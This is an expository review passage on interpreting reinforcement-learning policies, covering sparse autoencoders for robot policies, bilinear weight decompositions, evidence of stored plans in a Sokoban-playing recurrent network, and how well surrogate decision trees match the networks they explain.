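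When a sparse network still performs well, its connections can directly reveal a flaw in the policy. In Pong, the method produced policies with as few as 37 parameters, down from 435, that still won 21–0. These policies had so few connections that Soligo and colleagues could see from the network diagram that the opponent's position strongly influenced the agent's moves. They then trained new agents without that input, and these agents could still win every game. For this network, the diagram therefore resolves the question that the extracted Pong program left open.

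### Sparse autoencoders

Dividing a network into groups of neurons works badly if each neuron takes part in many jobs. This can happen through superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has neurons by giving each quantity its own pattern of activity across the whole layer. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that is trained to separate these quantities. It converts the layer's activity into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list.

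Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the standard loss, which training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (α₁ + α₂ + … ), where x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

x is the layer's actual activity and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Each u is the pattern for one feature, scaled to length 1, and each α is that feature's strength, which can't be negative. b is a constant. The first term penalises rebuilding errors, and the second penalises using many features.

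Suppose a layer has two neurons with activities 1.2 and 1.6, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity perfectly from the first two features, with a total strength of 2.8, or from the third alone, with a strength of 2. The second term is smaller when it uses the third feature alone. If the two neurons often rise together in this proportion, the third feature probably stands for something the network represents as a unit.

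### Features in a game with hidden rules

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to sort shapes into four buckets according to a rule it never sees, and is told only whether the game accepts each move. Each shape belonged in a different bucket under each of the two possible rules. The trained agent typically tried a move that fitted one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected it.

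Tan and colleagues added a third term to the loss to reward features from which a linear formula can predict the agent's scores for its actions. They then looked for precise features, those for which a given concept was true at least 80% of the time the feature was active. For each of the four bucket-choice concepts, such as "the agent chooses bucket 2", at least one precise feature was active whenever the concept was true, a recall of 100%. Recall averaged 79% for the four shapes.

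These figures are less impressive than they look. For the buckets, the concept was true on average only 51% of the time when at least one of the selected features was active, because each feature gives a few false alarms and these add up across features. The bucket is also part of the agent's action, and the third term in the loss trains the features to carry information about actions.

Some individual features had a clear interpretation. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put circles in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. But Tan and colleagues did not remove or change any features, so their evidence is correlational. A simple test would be to suppress this feature at the start of an episode and see whether the agent tries the other rule first.

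### Removing features from robot policies

Vision-language-action policies, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction, are much larger. They learn mostly from recorded demonstrations, but the same methods apply to them. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA and π0.5 on simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate.

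Their autoencoder keeps an average of 64 features active at a time instead of penalising total strength. To choose features for testing, they used the gripper's path to find key moments in each task and grouped similar moments into events, such as grasping or releasing an object. They then ranked the features in several ways. The event-aligned ranking places features higher if their strength changes sharply at these events, while another places them higher if their average strength over the whole task is high. They used a random selection of the remaining features as a control.

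An autoencoder never rebuilds a layer's activity perfectly, and small errors can be disastrous. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activity at layer 31 with the rebuilt version, without removing anything, success fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. At three earlier layers it fell almost to zero, even though the autoencoders accounted for 91% to 99.9% of the variation in activity. To remove a feature, they therefore left the original activity in place and subtracted only that feature's contribution:

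new activity = old activity − strength × pattern

They removed one feature at a time and averaged the results over the top five features in each ranking for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. In π0.5, a "backbone" processes the images and the instruction, and a separate "action expert" produces the movements.

| Where the feature was removed | Nothing removed | Event-aligned features | Most active features | Random features |
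|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, removing an event-aligned feature reduced success by 19 points on average, while removing a random one had no effect, so the timing of a feature's activity helped identify features that matter. Removing almost any highly ranked feature in the action expert made the robot fail completely, but no single feature in the backbone made much difference.

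Success rates alone do not show that a feature represents an event such as grasping, because a feature that carries part of every movement would produce the same pattern of failures. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, intervening on features chosen for one task lowered success nearly as much in other tasks, so Jin and colleagues suspect that many of these features belong to computations shared by all the movements.

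Changing a feature's strength gradually was more informative. When Jin and colleagues raised one feature in the action expert to 1.5 times its normal strength, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 trials. In another task, a second feature added 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. These effects on behaviour are specific, but the first feature came from the random selection, so the rankings had not identified it.

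### When a feature works backwards

Ahmed and colleagues put more effort into naming features. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "the gripper closes next" or "the arm moves down next", and gave a feature a name only if the concept was nearly always true when the feature was active. The name had to remain at least 90% precise in episodes not used to choose it. In OpenVLA, some names passed this test even on a task the autoencoder was not trained on, but no single neuron qualified for a name.

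They then tested the movement names by clamping, which means fixing a feature at a high strength while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement directions. The share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other features hardly affected it. This is the clearest match between a concept and its effect in any of these studies. However, clamping shows only that a feature can steer the arm. Removing the feature tests more directly how much the policy relies on it in normal operation.

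In π0.5, the same procedure had the opposite of the intended effect. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature named for movement in the positive x direction, the share of such steps fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when they clamped random features. They argue that the name is still right and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions, since other directions that predict the same movement also show it. Even so, anyone relying on the feature's correlation with movement would have predicted the wrong effect.

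Naming features well did not lead to accurate diagnoses either. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model describe each failed attempt from the record of named features. It identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts, and they attribute the errors to gaps in the list of concepts.

### Layers whose weights can be decomposed directly

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, redesign the network so that they can calculate features from its weights instead of learning them from recorded activity, as a sparse autoencoder does. They replace each ReLU layer with a bilinear one, which computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. Bilinear layers have no on/off switches, so the network has no linear regions to list. In four video games, the bilinear networks learned about as well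 as a ReLU version, and sometimes better.

The product of two weighted sums can always be rewritten as a sum of squares, each with a positive or negative coefficient:

output = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

Each f is a pattern called an eigenfilter, and its coefficient λ, the eigenvalue, gives its importance and sign. For example, x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first pattern responds when the two inputs have the same sign and raises the output, and the second responds when they have opposite signs and lowers it. The layers in these networks process images, so they apply the same patterns at every position.

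Oozeer and colleagues studied an agent that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They trained a probe on 4,000 mazes to detect cheese at one position, and it was almost always right. They then broke the probe down into simpler directions and calculated which eigenfilters in the preceding layer contributed most to the main direction. The strongest positive filter responded most to the cheese but also to other things, and the strongest negative filter cancelled much of that extra response. This analysis explains how the layer computes part of the signal that the probe reads, whereas the probe alone shows only that the information is present. However, the main direction accounts for only 30% of the probe, and covering 90% takes 16 directions.

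To test the effect on behaviour, Oozeer and colleagues removed eigenfilters and ran the agent in 20 mazes. The agent failed when they removed every eigenfilter from all the image-processing layers. It reached the cheese but made some wrong moves when they kept one per output, and it performed as well as before when they kept two. The last result follows from the algebra, because a product of two weighted sums never has more than two eigenfilters, as in the example above, so keeping two leaves the layer unchanged.

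In the layer that selects actions, each action had many eigenfilters, but the agent still solved nearly all the mazes when only the strongest one for each action remained. This shows that a few directions largely determine which action the agent chooses, but not what those directions represent.

The paper presents its results as evidence that the probes are causally relevant, but none of these experiments removed the filters that detect cheese. If the mouse depends on these filters, it should still be able to walk the corridors without them, but not head for the cheese.

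## Finding a plan inside a puzzle-solving network

Most of the parts described so far affect what a network does immediately. A network might also store moves it will make much later, and anyone who could read those moves would know where the agent was heading. The clearest example in reinforcement learning is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the agent has to push every box on a walled grid onto a target. The standard levels have 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner has no target, the level can't be solved. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns a point straight away, but it may also make the level unsolvable by blocking the only corridor to another box. An agent that follows immediate rewards will therefore ruin many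 levels in its first few moves.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game without giving it a model of the game or a routine for trying out moves in advance. It learned only from the rewards of actual play. The network, called a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, and its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, arranged in 32 board-sized grids called channels. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. The layer also receives the current board and a summary of the whole layer. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

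After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of test levels. A large image-processing network without a memory solved 96%, and a value iteration network, whose structure imitates a planning algorithm, solved 56%. The DRC also solved more levels when it had to stand still at the start, which gave it extra ticks before its first move. Guez and colleagues judged planning purely by behaviour, namely whether an agent copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra thinking time. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb might also meet these criteria, so later researchers looked inside the network.

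### Reading a future move from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that a network with this layout would plan square by square, and defined two concepts for every square:

- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the next box to leave this square will move, or "never" if no box will leave it again.
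- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto this square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the correct labels are known only after the episode. A probe has to predict them in advance from the network's memory. Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are about the simplest classifiers there are. For each label k, the probe has a list of weights w and computes

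score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. The label with the highest score is the prediction. With five labels, the probe has only 160 weights, and it uses the same ones on every square.

Suppose the memory held two numbers per square, with g = (2, 1) for one square, and the probe's weights were (1.5, −0.5) for "right" and (0.5, 1) for "never". "Right" would score 2.5 and "never" would score 2, so the probe would predict that a box will leave this square to the right.

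Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would have a high accuracy. They therefore used the F1 score, which is high for a label only if the probe finds most of the squares that have it and raises few false alarms. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. Averaged over the five labels, the scores for the network's second layer were:

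| Concept | Memory, one square | Memory, 3 × 3 squares | Board, one square | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

A probe using the network's memory at a single square predicts the next push much better than one using the patch of board around that square. Using more squares improves the board probes a lot and the memory probes hardly at all, which suggests that the network has already combined information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns. A probe with 160 weights can't solve Sokoban, so the network must have done most of the computation behind the memory probe's predictions, although a more powerful program could presumably predict the moves from the whole board.

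Bush and colleagues used the same method to rule out another hypothesis, that the network stores its future actions in order of time. They trained probes to predict the action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but they did only slightly better than probes given the board. The network's plan is organised more by location on the board, with a direction at each location, than by time.

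### How the arrows spread

Applying the probes to every square after every tick gives a series of maps. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the maps became steadily better predictions of what it later did. In hand-built levels, arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once, until the two ends met. Sometimes a short route appeared first, and a longer one that didn't block a corridor then replaced it. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one route then switched to another target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the agent evaluating its plans, but the examples were selected and don't show how often such changes happen.

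A more systematic test used levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor that has another box at its far end. If arrows have to spread back from the far end before the agent can avoid this mistake, longer corridors should require more thinking time. Consistent with this prediction, the agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps when it was ten squares long, and three when it was 14 squares long.

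Routes between boxes and targets formed even on boards with no agent, but in some cases they later disappeared, and Bush and colleagues can't explain why. When a new wall blocked a route partway through an episode, the arrows moved to another route. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the arrows moved in some levels but not others.

### Writing a different route into the memory

A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so the next step was to change the arrows. Adding the probe's weights for a label to the numbers on a square raises that label's score. In the two-number example, adding the weights for "never" changes g to (2.5, 2). The score for "right" is now 2.75 and the score for "never" is 3.25, so the probe's prediction changes to "never". If the network uses the same information, the agent's route should change too.

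Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short path at every step, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long path until the agent or box had set off along it. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long path. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

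| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights clearly did better than the random vectors, though results for the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation, which is that blocking the short route leaves the agent no other choice. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" labels, success fell much more for the agent's paths than for the boxes' routes.

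Another of their experiments is harder to explain in this way. It used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent would normally seal off, and without thinking time the agent solved none of them. Bush and colleagues wrote a single arrow at the corridor's entrance, for a later step into the corridor. Doing this at the second layer was highly successful at getting the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. The agent thus changed an earlier push to fit a later step, as one would expect if the arrows form a plan.

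These levels were all hand-built. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested another DRC on difficult levels from the standard collection. Adding the probe's weights wasn't enough, so they set the chosen label's score to a fixed high value and the others to zero. Rewriting a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have got the box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

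The probe for the agent's own steps had an F1 score of 0.72, but rewriting those steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by a less strict count. The network's plan therefore seems to be mainly about boxes, with the agent's steps mostly following from it.

### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan in the same network without a probe or a sparse autoencoder, by inspecting all 96 channels by hand. Twenty channels mark the squares from which a box will move in a particular direction, ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight indicate the next action, eight mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

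Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others, the long-term channels, cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network can therefore store two moves for the same square. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values stored in these channels and let the network recompute them from a single observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

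They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases and editing the agent channels in 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. Editing the channels for the next action worked almost every time, but this result is less informative because those channels feed almost directly into the output.

### How a path grows and how competing paths are settled

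Once the channels have a clear meaning, the kernels that connect them are easier to interpret. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 7. Kernels that detect boxes and targets place arrows on square 1, for the first push, and square 6, for the last. Plan-extension kernels then build the path inward from both ends. The forward kernel adds an arrow on square 2, because a box pushed right from square 1 arrives there. The backward kernel adds one on square 5, because a box must be pushed from there to reach square 6. A second round fills squares 3 and 4 and completes the path, which would have taken five rounds working from the box alone.

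Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the path from growing through them. The same kernels spread negative values back along the path, so a dead end erases the stretch that led to it and another branch can grow.

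To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues found places where part of a path was fading next to a negative value, and made that value positive. The neighbouring part of the path then survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions.

The network also chooses between competing paths. If short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the others until only the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally dropped one, but both stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions' channels.

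The network usually chooses short paths because their two ends meet sooner, and nothing in this mechanism measures a path's length. A long path with a head start should therefore be able to beat a short one. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path, but it chose the shorter one when the long path had three squares left and the short one had two.

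The main analysis covers one network, but an automated version of it found similar channels and kernels in four others trained from different random starting weights.

### Boards larger than any in training

The mechanism also helped to explain a failure on a large board. The network was trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and its final layers accept only that size. For larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small probe that reads the next action from the memory. The network then solved a winding level at 20 by 20 squares but failed on a 40 by 40 version. In the path channels, the plan's activity decayed as the path grew, and the path couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

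Based on this diagnosis, they multiplied the weights of the kernels that update the memory by 1.2. The activity then lasted long enough for the path to reach its end, and the network solved the 40 by 40 level. On a series of zigzag levels, the largest size it could solve rose from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but its detailed account gives 1.2.) These tests covered only a few hand-built levels, and the altered network still fails on much larger ones.

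### What a surrogate would have missed

A surrogate could in principle match every move this network makes in ordinary play without showing whether the network plans a route in advance or works out each move afresh, since both could produce the same moves. A route that the network discards before the agent starts moving can't be seen in the agent's actions. A surrogate also has nothing that corresponds to an unfinished path in memory, so it couldn't have predicted the choice of the 13-square path. Testing on larger boards would have revealed the failure at 40 by 40, but not which weights to change.

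The explanation is still incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how the network decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Someone trying to predict the agent's route would need to understand both the switching and these changes of plan.

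### Is it really a plan?

Intervening to change the arrows changes the agent's route. This is a good answer to the objection that the arrows only forecast what the agent will do and play no part in causing it. That objection is one version of a broader one, that "plan" is the researchers' label, since they chose the concepts, trained probes to find them and drew the arrows.

Whether a stored route that controls behaviour counts as a plan depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them is strong, but their evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it relies mostly on selected examples.

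Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions. They said a network represents a plan causally if a simple model can read the plan from the network's memory and changing the memory changes the actions to match. They defined "search" as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and thinking time didn't help more on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

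The path channels complicate this conclusion, since they show competing routes side by side and a way of choosing between them. The network also evaluates routes in a rudimentary sense, because it erases those that run into walls. But nobody has found that it estimates the return of each complete plan and compares the estimates, so "search" fits only loosely. "Plan" seems a fair name for the stored routes, though they are much simpler than the courses of action a planning staff compares.

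In the path-channel work, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimisation. This claim is less convincing because they treat the strength of activity in the path channels as a kind of value, but that strength doesn't reflect path length, even though the training reward penalises every step.

Another version of the objection is that the probe might do some of the planning itself. This is unlikely for a linear probe that reads one square, but it's a serious concern with more powerful decoders. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses it by decoding all the steps of a plan at once. A decoder that predicted one step at a time could use its earlier predictions to make the later ones fit, creating a coherent plan that wasn't in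 the network.

### Other networks and tasks

Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same kind of planning in a Sokoban network without memory, where the arrows develop from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. They also reported early probing results from a simplified Pac-Man. Both games take place on a grid, which suits this way of storing a plan, so it's unclear how far the findings extend to other tasks.

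Evidence of planning in language models depends on the model and the test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied cases such as the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model has yet to write. It found features in Qwen-3 models that encourage "an" where needed, and intervening on them affected the output. Such features were seldom active in smaller models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that a probe can read from places in the network where the information influences later text. It looked for those places by copying activity from one run of a model into another. Of the models it tested, only Gemma-3-27B had such a place at the line break, although probes could read suitable information more widely.

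AI agents can now do part of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of agents a trained DRC and asked them whether it plans, without giving them access to the paper by Bush and colleagues. (Chung co-wrote both papers.) The agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. They were better at probing than at interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends.

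Finding a plan inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it, as studies of the chess program Leela Chess Zero show. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the program's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output didn't. The later moves of the winning line were still readable in the network and affected its output, so look-ahead was working. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering the network away from this preference recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

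## How closely surrogates match the original network

Few people who rely on a policy network can take it apart as researchers did with the Sokoban player. Most will get a surrogate instead, and they need to know how well it matches the network. Studies usually report the surrogate's fidelity, its return or both. A surrogate can score well on one and poorly on the other, and neither measure shows whether it chooses actions for the same reasons as the network.

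### Calculating fidelity and the return gap

Let π(s) be the network's action in state s, π̂(s) the surrogate's action, and D the distribution that the states come from. Then

fidelity on D = probability that π̂(s) = π(s) when s comes from D

To estimate this, researchers draw a sample of states, run both models on each one and count the matches. For the return gap, they let each model control the agent for many episodes and compare the average returns, R:

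return gap = R(π) − R(π̂)

A positive gap means that the surrogate earns less than the network, and a negative gap means that it earns more.

This definition of fidelity suits actions chosen from a list. If the action is a quantity, such as a force, two models almost never output exactly the same number, so researchers measure the average squared difference or the correlation instead.

The drone network from earlier continues its mission if the battery level b is above both d + 0.1 and 2d − 0.4, where d is the distance to base. Suppose someone explains it with a simpler surrogate:

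continue if d ≤ 0.4 and b > 0.3

If all values of b and d between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the surrogate and the network disagree in 12.5% of states, so fidelity is 87.5%. In 10.5% of states, the surrogate turns back while the network continues, which wastes part of a mission. In the other 2%, the surrogate continues while the network turns back. For example, at a distance of 0.3 with a battery of 0.35, the surrogate continues, but the network continues only if the battery is above 0.4.

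The same surrogate has a very different fidelity if the states come from elsewhere:

| States sampled evenly from | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| All distances and battery levels | 87.5% |
| Distances up to 0.4 | 90% |
| Distances from 0.4 to 0.7 | 72% |
| Distances above 0.7 | 100% |
| The triangle where d ≤ 0.4 and b lies between 0.3 and d + 0.1 | 0% |

The triangle in the last row is the dangerous 2%. A drone that hovers at a distance of 0.3 while its battery runs down enters this region on every flight. The network sends the drone home when the battery falls to 0.4, but the surrogate does so only at 0.3. A mistake that is rare in a uniform sample can therefore be common in a particular mission.

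A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. A trivial surrogate that always turns back, and so never flies a mission, agrees with the drone network in 63.5% of all states, which makes a fidelity of 87.5% less impressive than it sounds.

### From one step to a whole episode

Small rates of disagreement add up over an episode. If a surrogate agrees with the network in 99% of states, and each step is independent, the chance of no disagreement in 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To raise that chance to 90%, the surrogate would need to agree in about 99.95% of states.

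Real disagreements between a surrogate and the original network cluster rather than occurring independently. In the hovering drone example, they disagree for many consecutive steps and then may not disagree again for the rest of the flight. At the same overall disagreement rate, clustering means that more episodes have no disagreement, but the others have longer runs of it. Per-step fidelity can therefore be the same for a surrogate that makes scattered, harmless mistakes and one that gets a single phase wrong in every tenth mission.

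### Recent experiments

SILVER, the older method behind one of the cart-pole rules in the first section, chooses its training states in an unusual way. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. Their version works as follows:

1. An image-processing network reduces each screen to 16 numbers, and the trained agent plays 1,000 episodes.
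2. For each state, the method calculates the Shapley value of every number, a measure of how much that number contributed to the chosen action.
3. It sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions, according to their Shapley values.
4. For every pair of clusters, it picks a state about equally far from both centres. It then asks the network which action it would take there. (The original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters, which works only with two actions.)
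5. It fits a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these states.

Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions form 36 pairs, so its surrogates learned from just 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so its surrogates learned from 153 states. All of these states lie near supposed borders between actions, but fidelity is averaged over 100 episodes of play, so the surrogates are tested on a different distribution of states from the one they were trained on.

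ReShap, the later method by Qian and colleagues, drops the border states and trains on every state from the 1,000 episodes. Its trees came within about 3% of the network's return for the PPO and DQN agents in both games. Linear regression did badly, with a return close to zero in RoadRunner, because it treats the action's number as a quantity. The numbers are only labels, but a prediction halfway between actions 6 and 8 comes out as action 7.

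ReShap's two Atari agents trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, each took the same action in every recorded state. The Ms. Pac-Man agent, for example, chose action 8 in all 173,506 states. A tree with a single leaf matches such an agent perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative, because they don't show how the network would act on a screen it never reached.

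Power-grid control is closer to practical use. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a PPO network on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network can choose among 219 ways of reconnecting equipment to relieve overloaded lines. They recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and sampled three actions per state from the network's action probabilities. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to this data, along with a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 much larger trees.

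Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, used a version of cart-pole in which the network sets the force on a continuous scale. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-failures. They also gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single test could take both into account. A tree at most seven levels deep was enough.

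In their pruning study, Ringer and Tokic measured return but not fidelity. The table compares all these surrogates, including Ringer and Tokic's trees before pruning.

| Study | Task | Surrogate | Fidelity | Network's return | Surrogate's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | Ms. Pac-Man (PPO) | Logistic regression | 82.9% | – | Noticeably lower |
| Qian and Zhao | RoadRunner (DQN) | Tree | 54.7% | – | Slightly higher |
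| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Power grid | Tree | 78.3% | 4,530 | 5,584 |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Power grid | Random forest | 63.3% | 4,530 | 5,581 |
| Al-Tamari and Kadour | Cart-pole | Tree | Strong correlation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ringer and Tokic | HalfCheetah | Tree | – | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d | Tree | – | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Ringer and Tokic | LunarLander | Tree | – | 149 | 233 |

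Fidelity and return are barely related here. On the power grid, the tree matches the network 15 percentage points more often than the forest does, yet their returns are almost identical. In Qian and Zhao's study, the surrogate with the higher fidelity is the one that plays badly, although the two surrogates come from different games.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also report that the tree's agreement rises to 99.9% if a match within the top three actions counts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network chose two actions far more often than the rest of the 149 (out of 219) it used in the recorded states, so a list of three has a good chance of including the right one. One branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts the most common action, so a rule that always chose that action might also agree quite often. A controller also carries out only one action,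 so a top-three match doesn't guarantee that it would do what the network does.

The cart-pole tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, so its return gap is zero. But the network holds the pole nearly still with small, smooth forces, while the tree "chatters", switching rapidly between pushing one way and the other. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this chattering could wear out a real machine. The return gap does not reflect this difference because the reward is one point for each step the pole stays up, regardless of how smoothly the controller moves it.

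### What the human studies measured

In Qian and Zhao's study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning saw game states together with a Ms. Pac-Man tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times, and after four questions the participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The later ReShap study, also on Ms. Pac-Man, used the same design with 50 people.

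In both studies, correct answers show only that people can follow the tree. Trust ratings are no better as evidence about the network, because people may also trust a tree that matches it poorly. A better test would give people the tree, ask them what the *network* will do next, and compare their answers with those of people who had only watched the network play.

The four questions in the ReShap study give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed in the paper tests feature 13 first, so nobody could have answered them with that tree. Qian and Zhao's worked example for the older SILVER tree tests features 2, 4 and 12, so the participants seem to have judged that tree instead. If so, the study provides little evidence about ReShap.

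### When the surrogate does better than the network

A surrogate that earns a higher return than its network, like the traffic-light trees in Ingolstadt, is a good replacement for the network but an inaccurate description of it. Two policies that choose the same action in every state they reach have the same expected return, so any real difference in return, in either direction, means that they act differently in some state that affects the return.

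The power-grid network kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 37 of 100 test episodes, and the tree did so in 59. The tree must therefore have acted differently from the network in at least 22 episodes, and probably in many more. The difference in performance is unlikely to be due to luck, because the difference in average reward is 1,054, about three times its standard error if the episodes are independent.

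Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons for the improvement. The network was only partly trained and still chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. The tree also learned only from stressed states, where decisions matter most. If the randomness is the main reason, having the network always take its most likely action should remove much of the gap. That comparison would help show whether the tree has a better policy or just a less random version of the network's.

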